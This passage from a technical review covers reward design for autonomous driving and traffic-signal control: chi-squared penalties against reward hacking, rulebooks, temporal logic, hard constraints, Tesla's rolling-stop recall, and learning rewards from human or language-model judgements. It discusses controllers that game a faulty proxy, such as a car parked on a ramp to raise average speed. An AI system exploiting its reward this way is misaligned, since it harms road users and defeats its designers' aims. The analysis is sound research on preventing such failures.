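P̄ and R̄ are the means of the rewards P and R under the base policy, and σ_P and σ_R are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on P does worse on the reference objective than the base policy does.

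Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. The comparison with the base policy gives a clear threshold for failure. Average speed at the merge meets both parts of the definition.

A poor base policy makes the threshold easy to pass. If a signal already keeps pedestrians waiting for 14 minutes, a new controller that keeps them waiting for 13 hasn't hacked its reward, as long as drivers do no worse. The definition only identifies controllers that make things worse than before, so a controller that passes can still be bad.

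Because the correlation holds only for familiar behaviour, the paper adds a penalty for departing from it. The controller maximizes:

J(π, P) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²)

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_base(s, a) − 1

μ(s, a) is the share of time the new controller spends in state s taking action a, and μ_base(s, a) is the same share for the base policy. Both shares give less weight to later steps. If the two policies behave identically, χ² is zero. The penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

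Suppose the only thing that varies is whether a car is stopped on the ramp. The base policy stops there 1 per cent of the time, and a new controller 50 per cent. Then χ² = 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 24.3, and its square root is 4.9. If the base policy stopped only 0.01 per cent of the time, the square root would be 50. If it never stopped, the penalty would be infinite.

Developers of language models commonly measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. In this example, it would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9 as the base policy's share of stopping fell from 1 to 0.01 per cent, so it discourages very unusual behaviour much less.

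The paper proves a minimum for the improvement in the reference objective, provided the new controller never does anything that the base policy never does:

improvement ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r

The improvement is in units of σ_R, and g is the proxy gain in units of σ_P. With r = 0.6 and √χ² = 0.5, the subtracted term is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A controller with g = 0.45 is certain to improve the reference objective by at least 0.08 standard deviations, while one with g = 0.3 has no guarantee of improvement. The controller that stops half the time would need a proxy gain of 3.9 standard deviations before improvement was guaranteed.

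### Results at the merge

To estimate χ² during training, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the controller's behaviour from the base policy's. At the merge, they used the imitation of human driving as the base policy. The table shows median scores on the reference objective, where closer to zero is better.

| Training | Reference objective |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57,380 |
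| Base policy | −2,280 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on states only | −2,180 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions only | −1,330 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1,150 |
| Reference objective itself | −930 |

With the penalty on states and actions, the controller closed 84 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the reference objective. It drove better than a policy that imitated people, even though it was trained on the same faulty proxy that had earlier led to a parked car.

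The KL penalty on actions closed 70 per cent of the gap, so the merge is not strong evidence that the new penalty is better than the usual one. The difference between the penalties was larger in the insulin simulation, where a controller can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. This hardly changes its actions but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The penalty on unusual states catches this drift, which the penalty on unusual actions misses.

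These figures are for the best strength of each type of penalty, which the researchers identified using the reference objective. A designer who could measure that objective on a real road would have little need for a proxy. The formula for λ has the same problem, because calculating r also requires measurements of the reference reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* retested the method in 2026 and found another weakness. The trained controllers still reached some states that the base policy never visited, where the penalty should have been infinite. The network that estimates χ² had not been trained enough to recognize these states, and training it for longer reduced the problem.

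The paper also proposes a stricter objective. Instead of trusting one proxy, the controller prepares for the worst reference reward that has the assumed correlation with it. In the notation above, with rewards in standard deviations, it maximizes:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the controller with g = 0.45, this guarantees an improvement of 0.10 instead of 0.08. The stricter formula gives a more exact worst case, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to any more controllers, because both formulas are positive under the same condition, g > √(1 − r²) × √χ².

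Controllers trained this way had better worst-case scores than those trained with the original penalty, as expected from training on the worst case. The two groups had similar scores on the reference objective. The evaluation left out runs that reached states unknown to the base policy and reported separately how much time controllers spent in those states. Parking on a ramp is dangerous because it is so unusual, so the worst-case scores may omit some of the behaviour that matters most.

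The researchers chose the assumed correlation, 0.3 for traffic, using the worst-case score without consulting the reference objective, which is a practical advantage. They also tested a version that assumes the reference reward is a weighted sum of known attributes and searches for the most damaging weights. This version did best when the list of attributes was complete, but lost much of its advantage when the reference reward contained an attribute missing from training. Preparing for wrong weights protects less against the omissions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

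### When the base policy is poor

The χ² penalty applies to every departure from the base policy, including improvements. Suppose an existing signal gives pedestrians a green light 0.1 per cent of the time, and a good controller would give them 20 per cent. Then √χ² is 6.3. If the existing signal already gave them 15 per cent, √χ² would be 0.14. The penalty is about 45 times as large in the first case, where pedestrians most need the change. A designer can lower the penalty, but that also weakens the protection against parking on ramps and similar exploits.

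*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested penalties of this kind with weaker base policies in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations and in a small grid world. For traffic, the base policy had learned from only a few demonstrations of simulated human driving. The researchers conclude that none of the penalties they tried succeeded because their base policies were not good enough.

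Their alternative keeps the faulty proxy and adds a correction. The program compares runs of the trained controller with runs of the base policy, receives a judgement of which run is better, and lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy scored too highly. The base policy is used for comparison, so the controller doesn't have to stay close to it. The method matched or beat all the other methods even when the base policy acted at random.

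The traffic results are the least decisive. In the other three simulations, the method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of training, but not at the merge. Each result averages only three training runs. The judgements, which people would have to supply on a real road, also came from the reference objective with some random error added, so the repair method used information about the goal that is not available when penalizing the unrepaired proxy.

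## Ranked rules and hard limits in place of a weighted sum

The penalties and corrections described so far keep the objective as one weighted sum, but designers can also combine the attributes in other ways. A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between every pair of attributes, including comfort and risk. Suppose a car loses 1 point each time it brakes hard and 1,000,000 points if it hits a pedestrian. It will avoid a hard stop whenever avoiding it raises the chance of hitting someone by less than one in a million. A collision penalty ten times as large lowers that threshold to one in ten million, but no finite penalty stops the car from trading safety for comfort.

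Designers have good reason to state openly how much weight an objective gives to risk, because every trip carries some risk and transport agencies already publish values for it. But designers can get that weight badly wrong, as the indifference points of published driving rewards showed. Ranked rules and hard limits let them avoid setting a weight, though they still have to make some of the same decisions in other forms.

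### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule gives a run a violation score, which is zero if the car complies and rises with severity. The scale matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If all speeding scored 1, a car that had to speed would score no better for keeping it brief. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still slows down.

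A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities. The designer can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When all the rules form a single order, the better run is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ. This is a lexicographic order, the kind dictionaries use for words.

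Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It can squeeze past in its own lane, cross the line to leave more room, or follow the cyclist for 40 seconds to the next junction. One rule requires 1.5 m of clearance.

| Option | Collision | Clearance (m short of 1.5) | Delay (s) | Solid line (m across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
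| Follow | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If the designer ranks the rules in the order of the columns, the car crosses the line, because crossing ties with following the cyclist on collision and clearance and causes less delay. If another car is coming the other way, crossing would cause a collision, so the car follows the cyclist. If the designer ranks the solid line above delay, the car follows even when the other lane is empty.

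If the designer ranks delay above both clearance and the solid line, but doesn't rank those two against each other, following the cyclist ranks last and the manufacturer can choose between the other two options. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because regulators could settle the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest open. But the same ranking is dangerous when oncoming traffic blocks the other lane, because it would make the car squeeze past the cyclist.

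NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals. They allow designers to merge rules of equal rank with a weighted sum.

Ranking doesn't correct a rule that measures the wrong thing. The 25 rules in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) include two that measure how closely the car follows a recorded trip and two placeholders that no run can violate.

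### Small gains and tolerances

Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In the cyclist example, the car would cross the solid line whether that saved one second or 40. *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) ranks safety first, then lane permissions, comfort and energy use. Applied strictly, that order would justify burning any amount of fuel for a slightly smoother ride. Lower rules also only break ties, and exact ties are rare when scores are continuous, so those rules may hardly ever matter.

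In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives an example of a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement. The pedestrians might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The collision rule's score is the square of the impact speed, and the table shows the expected score.

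| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting someone | Collision score | Lane deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 0 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If collisions rank first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort below them, the car brakes hard to a stop. A car that followed this ranking strictly would do so whenever it passed similar pedestrians. Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a tolerance γ and count only the risk ρ above it:

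violation = max(ρ − γ, 0)

If the tolerance for collisions is 0.225, keeping the same speed counts as fully compliant and is the chosen option. If the tolerance is zero for collisions and 1 m for lane keeping, the car moves sideways.

The designer therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A collision tolerance of 0.225 permits a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting someone at 54 km/h each time the car passes such a group. The probabilities are illustrative, but setting real tolerances would involve the same choice. Unlike a weight, a tolerance lets the car use all the permitted risk for a trivial gain in comfort, but doesn't let it exceed that risk even slightly for a large gain.

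Some methods instead ignore small differences between options, which can make preferences circular. Suppose differences in clearance of up to 0.1 m count as ties, and delay breaks the tie. Option A has no shortfall in clearance and a 30-second delay, B is 0.1 m short with a 20-second delay, and C is 0.2 m short with a 10-second delay. B beats A and C beats B on delay, but A beats C on clearance. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds for each rule avoid such cycles.

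Another approach lets a lower-ranked objective worsen a higher-ranked one by up to a set proportion of the higher one's best value. *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) uses this approach to sort data into groups. It wouldn't help with the pedestrians, because the lowest possible collision risk is zero and any proportion of zero is zero.

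Strict rankings can also make it harder for software to find a good path. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tested a planner that optimizes one level at a time and locks in each result before moving to the next. In two of 150 scenarios, the planner settled on a poor solution at the lane-keeping level that the lower levels couldn't undo, and the vehicle left the road and stopped.

The right order of rules can depend on the situation, even when the rules are well defined. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) ranked groups of driving rules and compared the ranking with people's choices between pairs of simulated runs. The ranking matched 80.9 per cent of the choices. That is close to the limit set by disagreement among people, since the typical participant matched the majority about 84 per cent of the time.

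In one mismatch, pedestrians walked close to the car. The ranking favoured swerving to restore clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Agreement rose to 86 per cent when Chang and colleagues chose a separate ranking for each scenario, though they chose those rankings to fit the same judgements.

### Signal temporal logic

Engineers can write rules about behaviour over time in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If d(t) is the distance to a cyclist in metres at time t, the rule "always keep more than 2 m away" for a run of T seconds is:

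always, for t from 0 to T: d(t) > 2

The logic also gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative if it breaks the rule. For this rule, robustness is the margin at the worst moment:

robustness = minimum over t of (d(t) − 2)

The robustness score here is the car's minimum distance minus 2 m, so a car that never comes closer than 2.3 m scores 0.3. A car that comes within 1.5 m scores −0.5, whether it stays there for half a second or 30 seconds. One that comes within 1.4 m for half a second scores −0.6, which is worse than 30 seconds at 1.5 m. The score does not depend on how long a violation lasts, so once a car has come too close, a controller that maximizes robustness does not score higher by moving it away quickly.

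Adding up the shortfall over time would account for duration, but ten seconds at 1.9 m would then count the same as one second at 1 m. Chang and colleagues normally score clearance by its worst moment. When they used the sum instead, only six preferences in their whole dataset reversed and agreement with people barely changed, so the choice may matter little for runs like those.

They found another flaw in the rule for staying on the road. Robustness can measure how much of the car's area lies outside the road, but that figure stops rising once the whole car is off the road. A car one metre from the road would then score the same as one in the middle of a field, so they added a term for distance from the road.

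*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of learned controllers, specifies requirements in this logic for nine systems, including cruise control, automatic parking, a wind turbine and a water tank. For cruise control, the car always had to keep a safe distance, and its speed had to reach at least 1 m/s at some point, so a controller could not pass by keeping the car still.

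Song and colleagues ran each controller with 100 random inputs. Conventional controllers did at least as well as learned ones on the strict safety requirements in seven of the nine systems. The learned controllers were safer for the water tank and a steam condenser, where the conventional ones overshot their targets.

A search program can also look for failures by changing the inputs to push robustness below zero. The conventional cruise controller kept a safe distance in all the random tests, but the most effective search found a violation in 16 of 30 attempts.

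Later benchmarks test planners against more detailed traffic rules. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), standard planners scored between 2.9 and 9.0 per cent on traffic-sign compliance. Extra training aimed at the rules raised one planner's score from about 6 to 72.3 per cent. Its remaining errors were mostly in giving way and in choosing a route that the signs allow. The improvement suggests that the planners could learn to follow many of the signs but had not done so in their original training.

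### Constraints

A hard limit keeps an attribute out of the sum altogether. In constrained reinforcement learning, the controller maximizes its usual objective J(π) while keeping a separate cost below a limit:

maximize J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C is the expected value of the quantity being limited, such as the average time a pedestrian waits, and d is the limit. A common method trains the controller to maximize J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), raising λ while J_C exceeds d and lowering it when J_C is below d. The controller is still maximizing a weighted sum at any moment, but the algorithm finds the weight and the designer chooses only the limit. The public can more easily debate a 60-second limit on the average wait than a λ of 0.4.

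A limit on an average doesn't protect each person. A 60-second limit on the average wait is met even if half the pedestrians wait 10 seconds and half wait 110. A designer can instead limit the probability of a bad outcome. Wongpiromsarn shows that this is equivalent to a rulebook with two levels, with the limit ranked above performance. Such a limit ignores severity, so a collision at walking speed counts the same as one at 50 km/h.

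Hard limits also fail when no available action satisfies them. If a child runs out too close for the car to stop, a rule against all collisions doesn't help it choose what to do. In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, some combinations of the building managers' limits left the controller with no permitted action. A rulebook avoids this problem because it compares violations instead of forbidding them, so the car can still choose the least harmful option.

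### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety is a set of hard limits that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It includes a formula for the distance a car should keep from the one in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, might still be accelerating at a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

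Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d_min = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

The result depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the other driver. If b_max is set to 6 m/s², the required distance falls to 48 m, which may not be enough if the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car hits a wall and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 81.5 m, but the formula does not require it to allow for such a stop.

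A cautious assumption also reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If each car is 5 m long, one lane carries at most about 1,170 cars an hour at a spacing of 56.5 m and about 1,350 at 48 m. Setting b_max therefore trades safety against traffic flow, even though the formula contains no weight for flow.

The model also assigns responsibility for accidents. Censi and colleagues argue that a rulebook can fully capture this idea by giving avoidance of collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoidance of those that other drivers cause. They tested such a ranking in a simulation in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m away from a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, which could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were its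 own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

The second ranking allows a faster collision to avoid blame. That could make sense to a manufacturer worried about liability, but the people in both vehicles might prefer a slower collision. Censi and colleagues believe priorities about safety and liability should come from national or global regulations after public debate, not from engineers.

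### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function in the United States, deciding for itself when some of its cars could break a traffic rule. The function let them slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely if the junction looked empty, as many human drivers do.

The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the conditions. The driver had to enable the function, and it worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h) in good visibility, and its software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

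In the terms used above, Tesla gave the stop rule a tolerance of 5.6 mph under certain conditions. The trade publication Motor Authority reported that rolling stops violate the law in most states. After meeting the regulator twice in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, though it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

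The function relied on the car's software to establish that a junction was empty. A full stop at a junction that really is empty delays the car and does little for safety, but when the software has missed someone, the stop gives it more time to detect them. The software cannot identify those cases in advance, so the conditions gave the least protection when a full stop was most useful.

Cars still failed to stop after the recall. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas with "Full Self-Driving Beta" software, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included incomplete stops at stop signs.

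### Can non-experts write objectives?

If the public is to help set these rules, people without technical training must be able to write them or at least predict their effects. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares two ways of telling a machine what to do. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". A reward gives points for taking a particular action while a particular fact is true.

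Thirty people took part in the main study, of whom 21 had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and charge its battery. Fifteen participants watched videos of each task and wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour shown. The other 15 received a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

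| Test | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, videos that highlight changing facts | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, rewards for facts alone | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93.3% | 91.1% |

The researchers expected goals to be easier to write than rewards, but in the main study people wrote correct rewards more often than correct goals. The most common mistake with goals was including a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot put it down at the end, so no plan could achieve the whole list. When new videos showed which facts stopped being true, the gap between goals and rewards mostly disappeared, though only five people took part in that test.

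The scoring was somewhat lenient towards rewards, because a reward counted as correct if it could produce the behaviour in the video, even if other behaviour would have earned as many points. Without those cases, the share of correct rewards in the main study falls to 37.8 per cent, still about twice the share for goals.

Participants nevertheless preferred goals. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward, and they rated rewards as more demanding. Almost 87 per cent of those who wrote both found goals easier. People's confidence in a format is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it.

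The high prediction scores are encouraging, but participants had only three videos to choose from, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. The tasks were also small, with six or seven facts and no randomness. A reward that reproduces one video might still fail in a situation the video doesn't show.

Rani and colleagues did not test ranked rules or temporal logic. Temporal logic might suit the people who listed intermediate steps, because it can express "eventually hold the suitcase, and later put it down". Those people went wrong partly because they described the task as a series of steps, which a list of final facts cannot express.

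## Learning the objective from people's judgements

Fewer than half of the rewards that people wrote in Rani and colleagues' main study produced the right behaviour. Preference learning gives people the easier task of choosing which of two runs of a system they prefer. A program fits a score to their choices, and a controller trains on that score. This can capture judgements that people find hard to put into a formula, such as when a driver has good reason to cross a lane line. But the result depends on who chose, what they could see and which runs they compared.

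### From choices to a score

The program gives each trajectory A a score r(A), usually by adding up a learned reward over its steps. It assumes that people tend to choose the run with the higher score, but not every time:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. To fit the score, the program adjusts the reward until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability.

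The difference between two outcomes' scores depends on how consistently people choose between them, not directly on how much they care. Nearly everyone prefers a parked car to a crash. If a crash scores 8 points less than staying parked, the formula gives 100 unanimous choices a probability of 97 per cent. A difference of 5,000 points raises that to almost 100 per cent, so the choices barely help to distinguish the two penalties. But if arriving scores 1 point more than staying parked, driving breaks even at 8 completed trips per crash with the smaller penalty and 5,000 with the larger. A designer can't learn from simple comparisons like this one how heavily to penalize a crash. Choices between small risks could provide that information, though people have little practice at making them.

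In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues first trained a simulated car with a reward function that favored speed and penalized collisions and lane changes. Evaluators then watched pairs of clips and chose the driving style they preferred, or skipped the pair if they had no preference. A reward function fitted to these choices replaced the original, and further training produced cautious and aggressive versions of the controller. Because the replacement removed the explicit collision penalty, any such penalty had to be learned from the evaluators' choices.

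Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain how people drive. It needs recordings of driving instead of comparisons, but it assumes that what drivers did is close to what they wanted. Comparisons can also cover behaviour that nobody should demonstrate on a real road, such as a near miss, because people can judge it in a simulator.

### Where people and the driving score disagree

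*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how EPDMS, the extended score of the NAVSIM driving benchmark, rates trained human drivers. The drivers averaged 0.90 on the standard test, and their lowest subscores were for lane keeping and progress, at 0.87 each. EPDMS can deduct points when a driver moves away from the centre of the lane to pass a stopped vehicle, or slows down out of caution or courtesy.

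The researchers collected 5,730 pairs of paths, each pairing the human driver's path with an alternative. In one group of pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In another, the alternative made more progress than the human driver, and both paths scored full marks on every other measure. EPDMS matched the annotator's judgement on 41.4 per cent of the 1,166 test pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

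That figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, because Song and colleagues looked for scenes where EPDMS was likely to fail. In the second group, EPDMS always scores the faster path higher, so it agreed with the annotator only in the 199 of 503 pairs where the annotator preferred that path. The test may also have penalised poor lane keeping more than EPDMS usually does. EPDMS normally exempts rules that the human driver also broke, which would have given the human drivers full marks for lane keeping. Their average was 0.87, which suggests that the researchers left the exemption out.

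They then trained a vision-language model to choose between the paths. It receives camera images, an overhead map, the car's current motion and the two disputed subscores, and it writes out its reasoning before choosing. Its choice matched the annotator's on 76.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without extra training.

The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always picking that path would have matched the annotator's choice 78 per cent of the time. The model's input doesn't label the human's path, but the model could still do well by recognizing what human driving looks like, without identifying why the driver left the lane or slowed down. The model's choice also changed in about 18 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

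### Who labelled the DriveCritic data

According to Song and colleagues, the paper's main author labelled the whole test set and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. For the training pairs, the researchers marked the human driver's path as preferred in all 2,626 pairs of the first group and had GPT-5 label the 1,938 pairs of the second, using instructions drawn from the author's guidelines, so no person compared the training pairs. GPT-5's labels had matched the author's on 82 per cent of the second group's test pairs.

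*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead says that GPT-4 annotated the test pairs and humans verified them. The discrepancy is surprising because the two papers share two authors. The original account is more likely to be right, because it is much more detailed and was written by the people who built the dataset. On that account, the 76 per cent measures agreement with one researcher, who had more than five years' experience in the field but may not judge driving as most passengers or pedestrians would.

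### Choosing which rules apply

Sun and colleagues keep the rules behind EPDMS but use a vision-language model to select the ones relevant to each scene. Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass a stopped lorry, and gets no marks for lane keeping but full marks for everything else. With weights of 5 for progress, 5 for time-to-collision, 2 for comfort and 2 for lane keeping, it scores 12/14, or 0.86. If the model excludes lane keeping, the score becomes 12/12, or 1.

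The model learned from annotators' judgements of whether human driving was reasonable in its context. The dataset contains 33,577 two-second windows from scenes where the rules gave human drivers low scores. Annotators considered the driving unreasonable in 15.3 per cent of them, which suggests that not every recorded drive is a good example to copy. If the driving was reasonable but scored badly on a rule, the researchers labelled that rule irrelevant to the scene.

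In the test set, DriveJudge had a 79 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen reasonable drive above an unreasonable one, compared with 58 per cent for EPDMS. But the model can leave out existing rules and cannot add missing ones. One of the unreasonable drives in the dataset goes through a red light, and none of DriveJudge's seven rules covers traffic lights.

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, where it agreed with the labels 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for DriveCritic. Before the test, they removed 304 pairs they considered ambiguous, leaving 862. That is also the number of second-group pairs in which the DriveCritic annotator preferred the slower, human path.

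Other results suggest that the filter removed every second-group pair in which the annotator favoured holding back. Choosing the path closest to the recorded drive always selects the human's path, and this method was right in 608 of the 862 remaining pairs (70.53 per cent). The annotator had preferred the human's path in exactly 608 first-group pairs. Removing those second-group pairs would also explain why EPDMS, which always scores the faster path higher in that group, improved from 41.4 to 56.5 per cent. If the filter did remove them, the filtered test no longer shows whether a metric scores the slower path higher when there is a good reason to drive slowly, which was half the purpose of the original.

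### A language model as the judge of traffic

Traffic signals present a different problem, since few people can look at the state of a junction and say how good it is. *C2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to a language model. Its reward is meant to cover safety and comfort as well as pressure, the difference between the queues entering and leaving a junction.

A program first writes a caption that describes the junction at one moment, using fixed fields and units. The fields include the current phase and how long it has lasted, the queue and pressure on each approach, average delay, throughput, time-to-collision, harsh braking and the risk of someone running a red light. The caption also gives the speed, acceleration and position of the car nearest the stop line.

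The program then selects pairs of captions, favouring pairs that differ clearly in congestion or safety and pairs from the same junction a short time apart. A language model with a fixed prompt chooses the better traffic state in each pair, and the researchers discard the pairs it can't decide. They fit a score r to the remaining choices with the formula above. This happens before the controller trains, so the language model never operates the signals.

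During training, a hand-written safety mask m equals 1 if time-to-collision is long enough, the car nearest the stop line isn't accelerating or braking too hard, and there is no red-light warning. Otherwise it is 0. The reward is:

reward = ordinary reward + λ × m × r − κ × (1 − m)

In an unsafe state, the mask removes the learned score and the last term subtracts a penalty κ. The penalty is necessary because r can be negative. Without it, if r is −2 and λ is 1, making the state unsafe would raise the reward by 2 points.

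The weight λ increases gradually, so the controller first learns from the ordinary reward. Before adding the three terms, the program rescales each one by its own average and standard deviation and limits extreme values. Doubling a term also doubles its standard deviation, so the rescaling largely cancels the designer's choice of λ and κ and gives the three terms similar influence.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulations of three cities. The table shows average travel times over five training runs.

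| Network | Signals | Comparison controller (s) | C²T (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, first period | 12 | 62.3 | 56.1 | −10.0% |
| Jinan, second period | 12 | 58.9 | 53.0 | −10.0% |
| Hangzhou, first period | 16 | 71.4 | 65.1 | −8.8% |
| Hangzhou, second period | 16 | 68.1 | 62.4 | −8.4% |
| New York | 196 | 95.0 | 87.9 | −7.5% |

Queues and waiting times fell too, and the researchers report longer times to collision and less harsh braking in Jinan and Hangzhou. The travel times are puzzlingly short, since trips took about five times as long on the 16-signal Hangzhou grid that Al Rafi and colleagues used. The two papers may use different traffic or measure trips differently, so the relative improvements are easier to interpret than the absolute times.

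A score fitted to traffic in Jinan cut travel time in Hangzhou from 72.5 to 68.9 seconds without any new labels. Adding 1 per cent of the usual number of labels lowered it to 67.3 seconds.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the learned score, performance fell almost to the level of the ordinary reward, so most of the improvement in traffic flow came from the score. Without the mask, time-to-collision and harsh braking became noticeably worse. Much of the safety therefore came from a rule the researchers wrote themselves, even though the language model had safety information when it chose between states.

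The format of the captions also mattered. The fitted score's agreement with the language model's choices was 0.78 with both captions and numbers, 0.67 with numbers alone, and 0.60 when the researchers shuffled the fields or removed the units. Guessing would score 0.5.

### Is C²T aligned with people?

Chen and colleagues call their reward "human-aligned", but a language model made all the choices behind it, and they don't compare those choices with people's in their main experiments. A language model may well share common opinions about traffic, since it learned from what people wrote. This makes the claim worth testing, but it doesn't show that the reward matches people's judgements.

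The model also can't take into account anything the captions leave out, such as pedestrians, the number of people on a bus or the longest wait. A driver who has waited ten minutes at a red light on a side street appears as a queue of one, the same as a driver who has just arrived. Asking people to compare the captions wouldn't solve this, because they would lack the same information.

The evaluation has similar limits. It measures travel time, queues, waiting time, time-to-collision and harsh braking, most of which are in the captions or closely related to something that is. The results are good evidence that C²T improves these metrics. Training another controller on a simple weighted sum of the same metrics would test whether the language model's judgement adds anything. If that controller did equally well, the benefit would come from measuring more things rather than from the model's common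 sense about how to weigh them.

### Passengers with different preferences

Passengers in a private car can have their own objective. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that learns how much a passenger cares about speed, gentle acceleration and motion sickness. On a simulated highway, it plans ten seconds ahead by minimizing a weighted sum of penalties. The weight on collision risk stays fixed while the controller learns the others, and a separate safety check can override the plan.

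The controller assumes that passengers prefer the drive with the higher average emotion score, rather than having them compare trips directly. A monitoring system in the car might supply these scores. The controller then fits the weights with the same formula as before.

The researchers tested this on three simulated passengers and used formulas to calculate their emotion scores. The table applies those formulas to two invented drives, both in a straight line at constant speed. One is at 24 m/s with a motion sickness score of 3, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The other is at 18 m/s with no motion sickness.

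| Passenger | What the emotion score measures | Fast drive | Slow drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Speed | 24 | 18 |
| Bob | Speed, minus penalties for acceleration and 4 points per unit of sickness | 12 | 18 |
| Zoey | A share of 25 m/s while sickness is below 1, otherwise −1,000 per unit of sickness | −3,000 | 0.72 |

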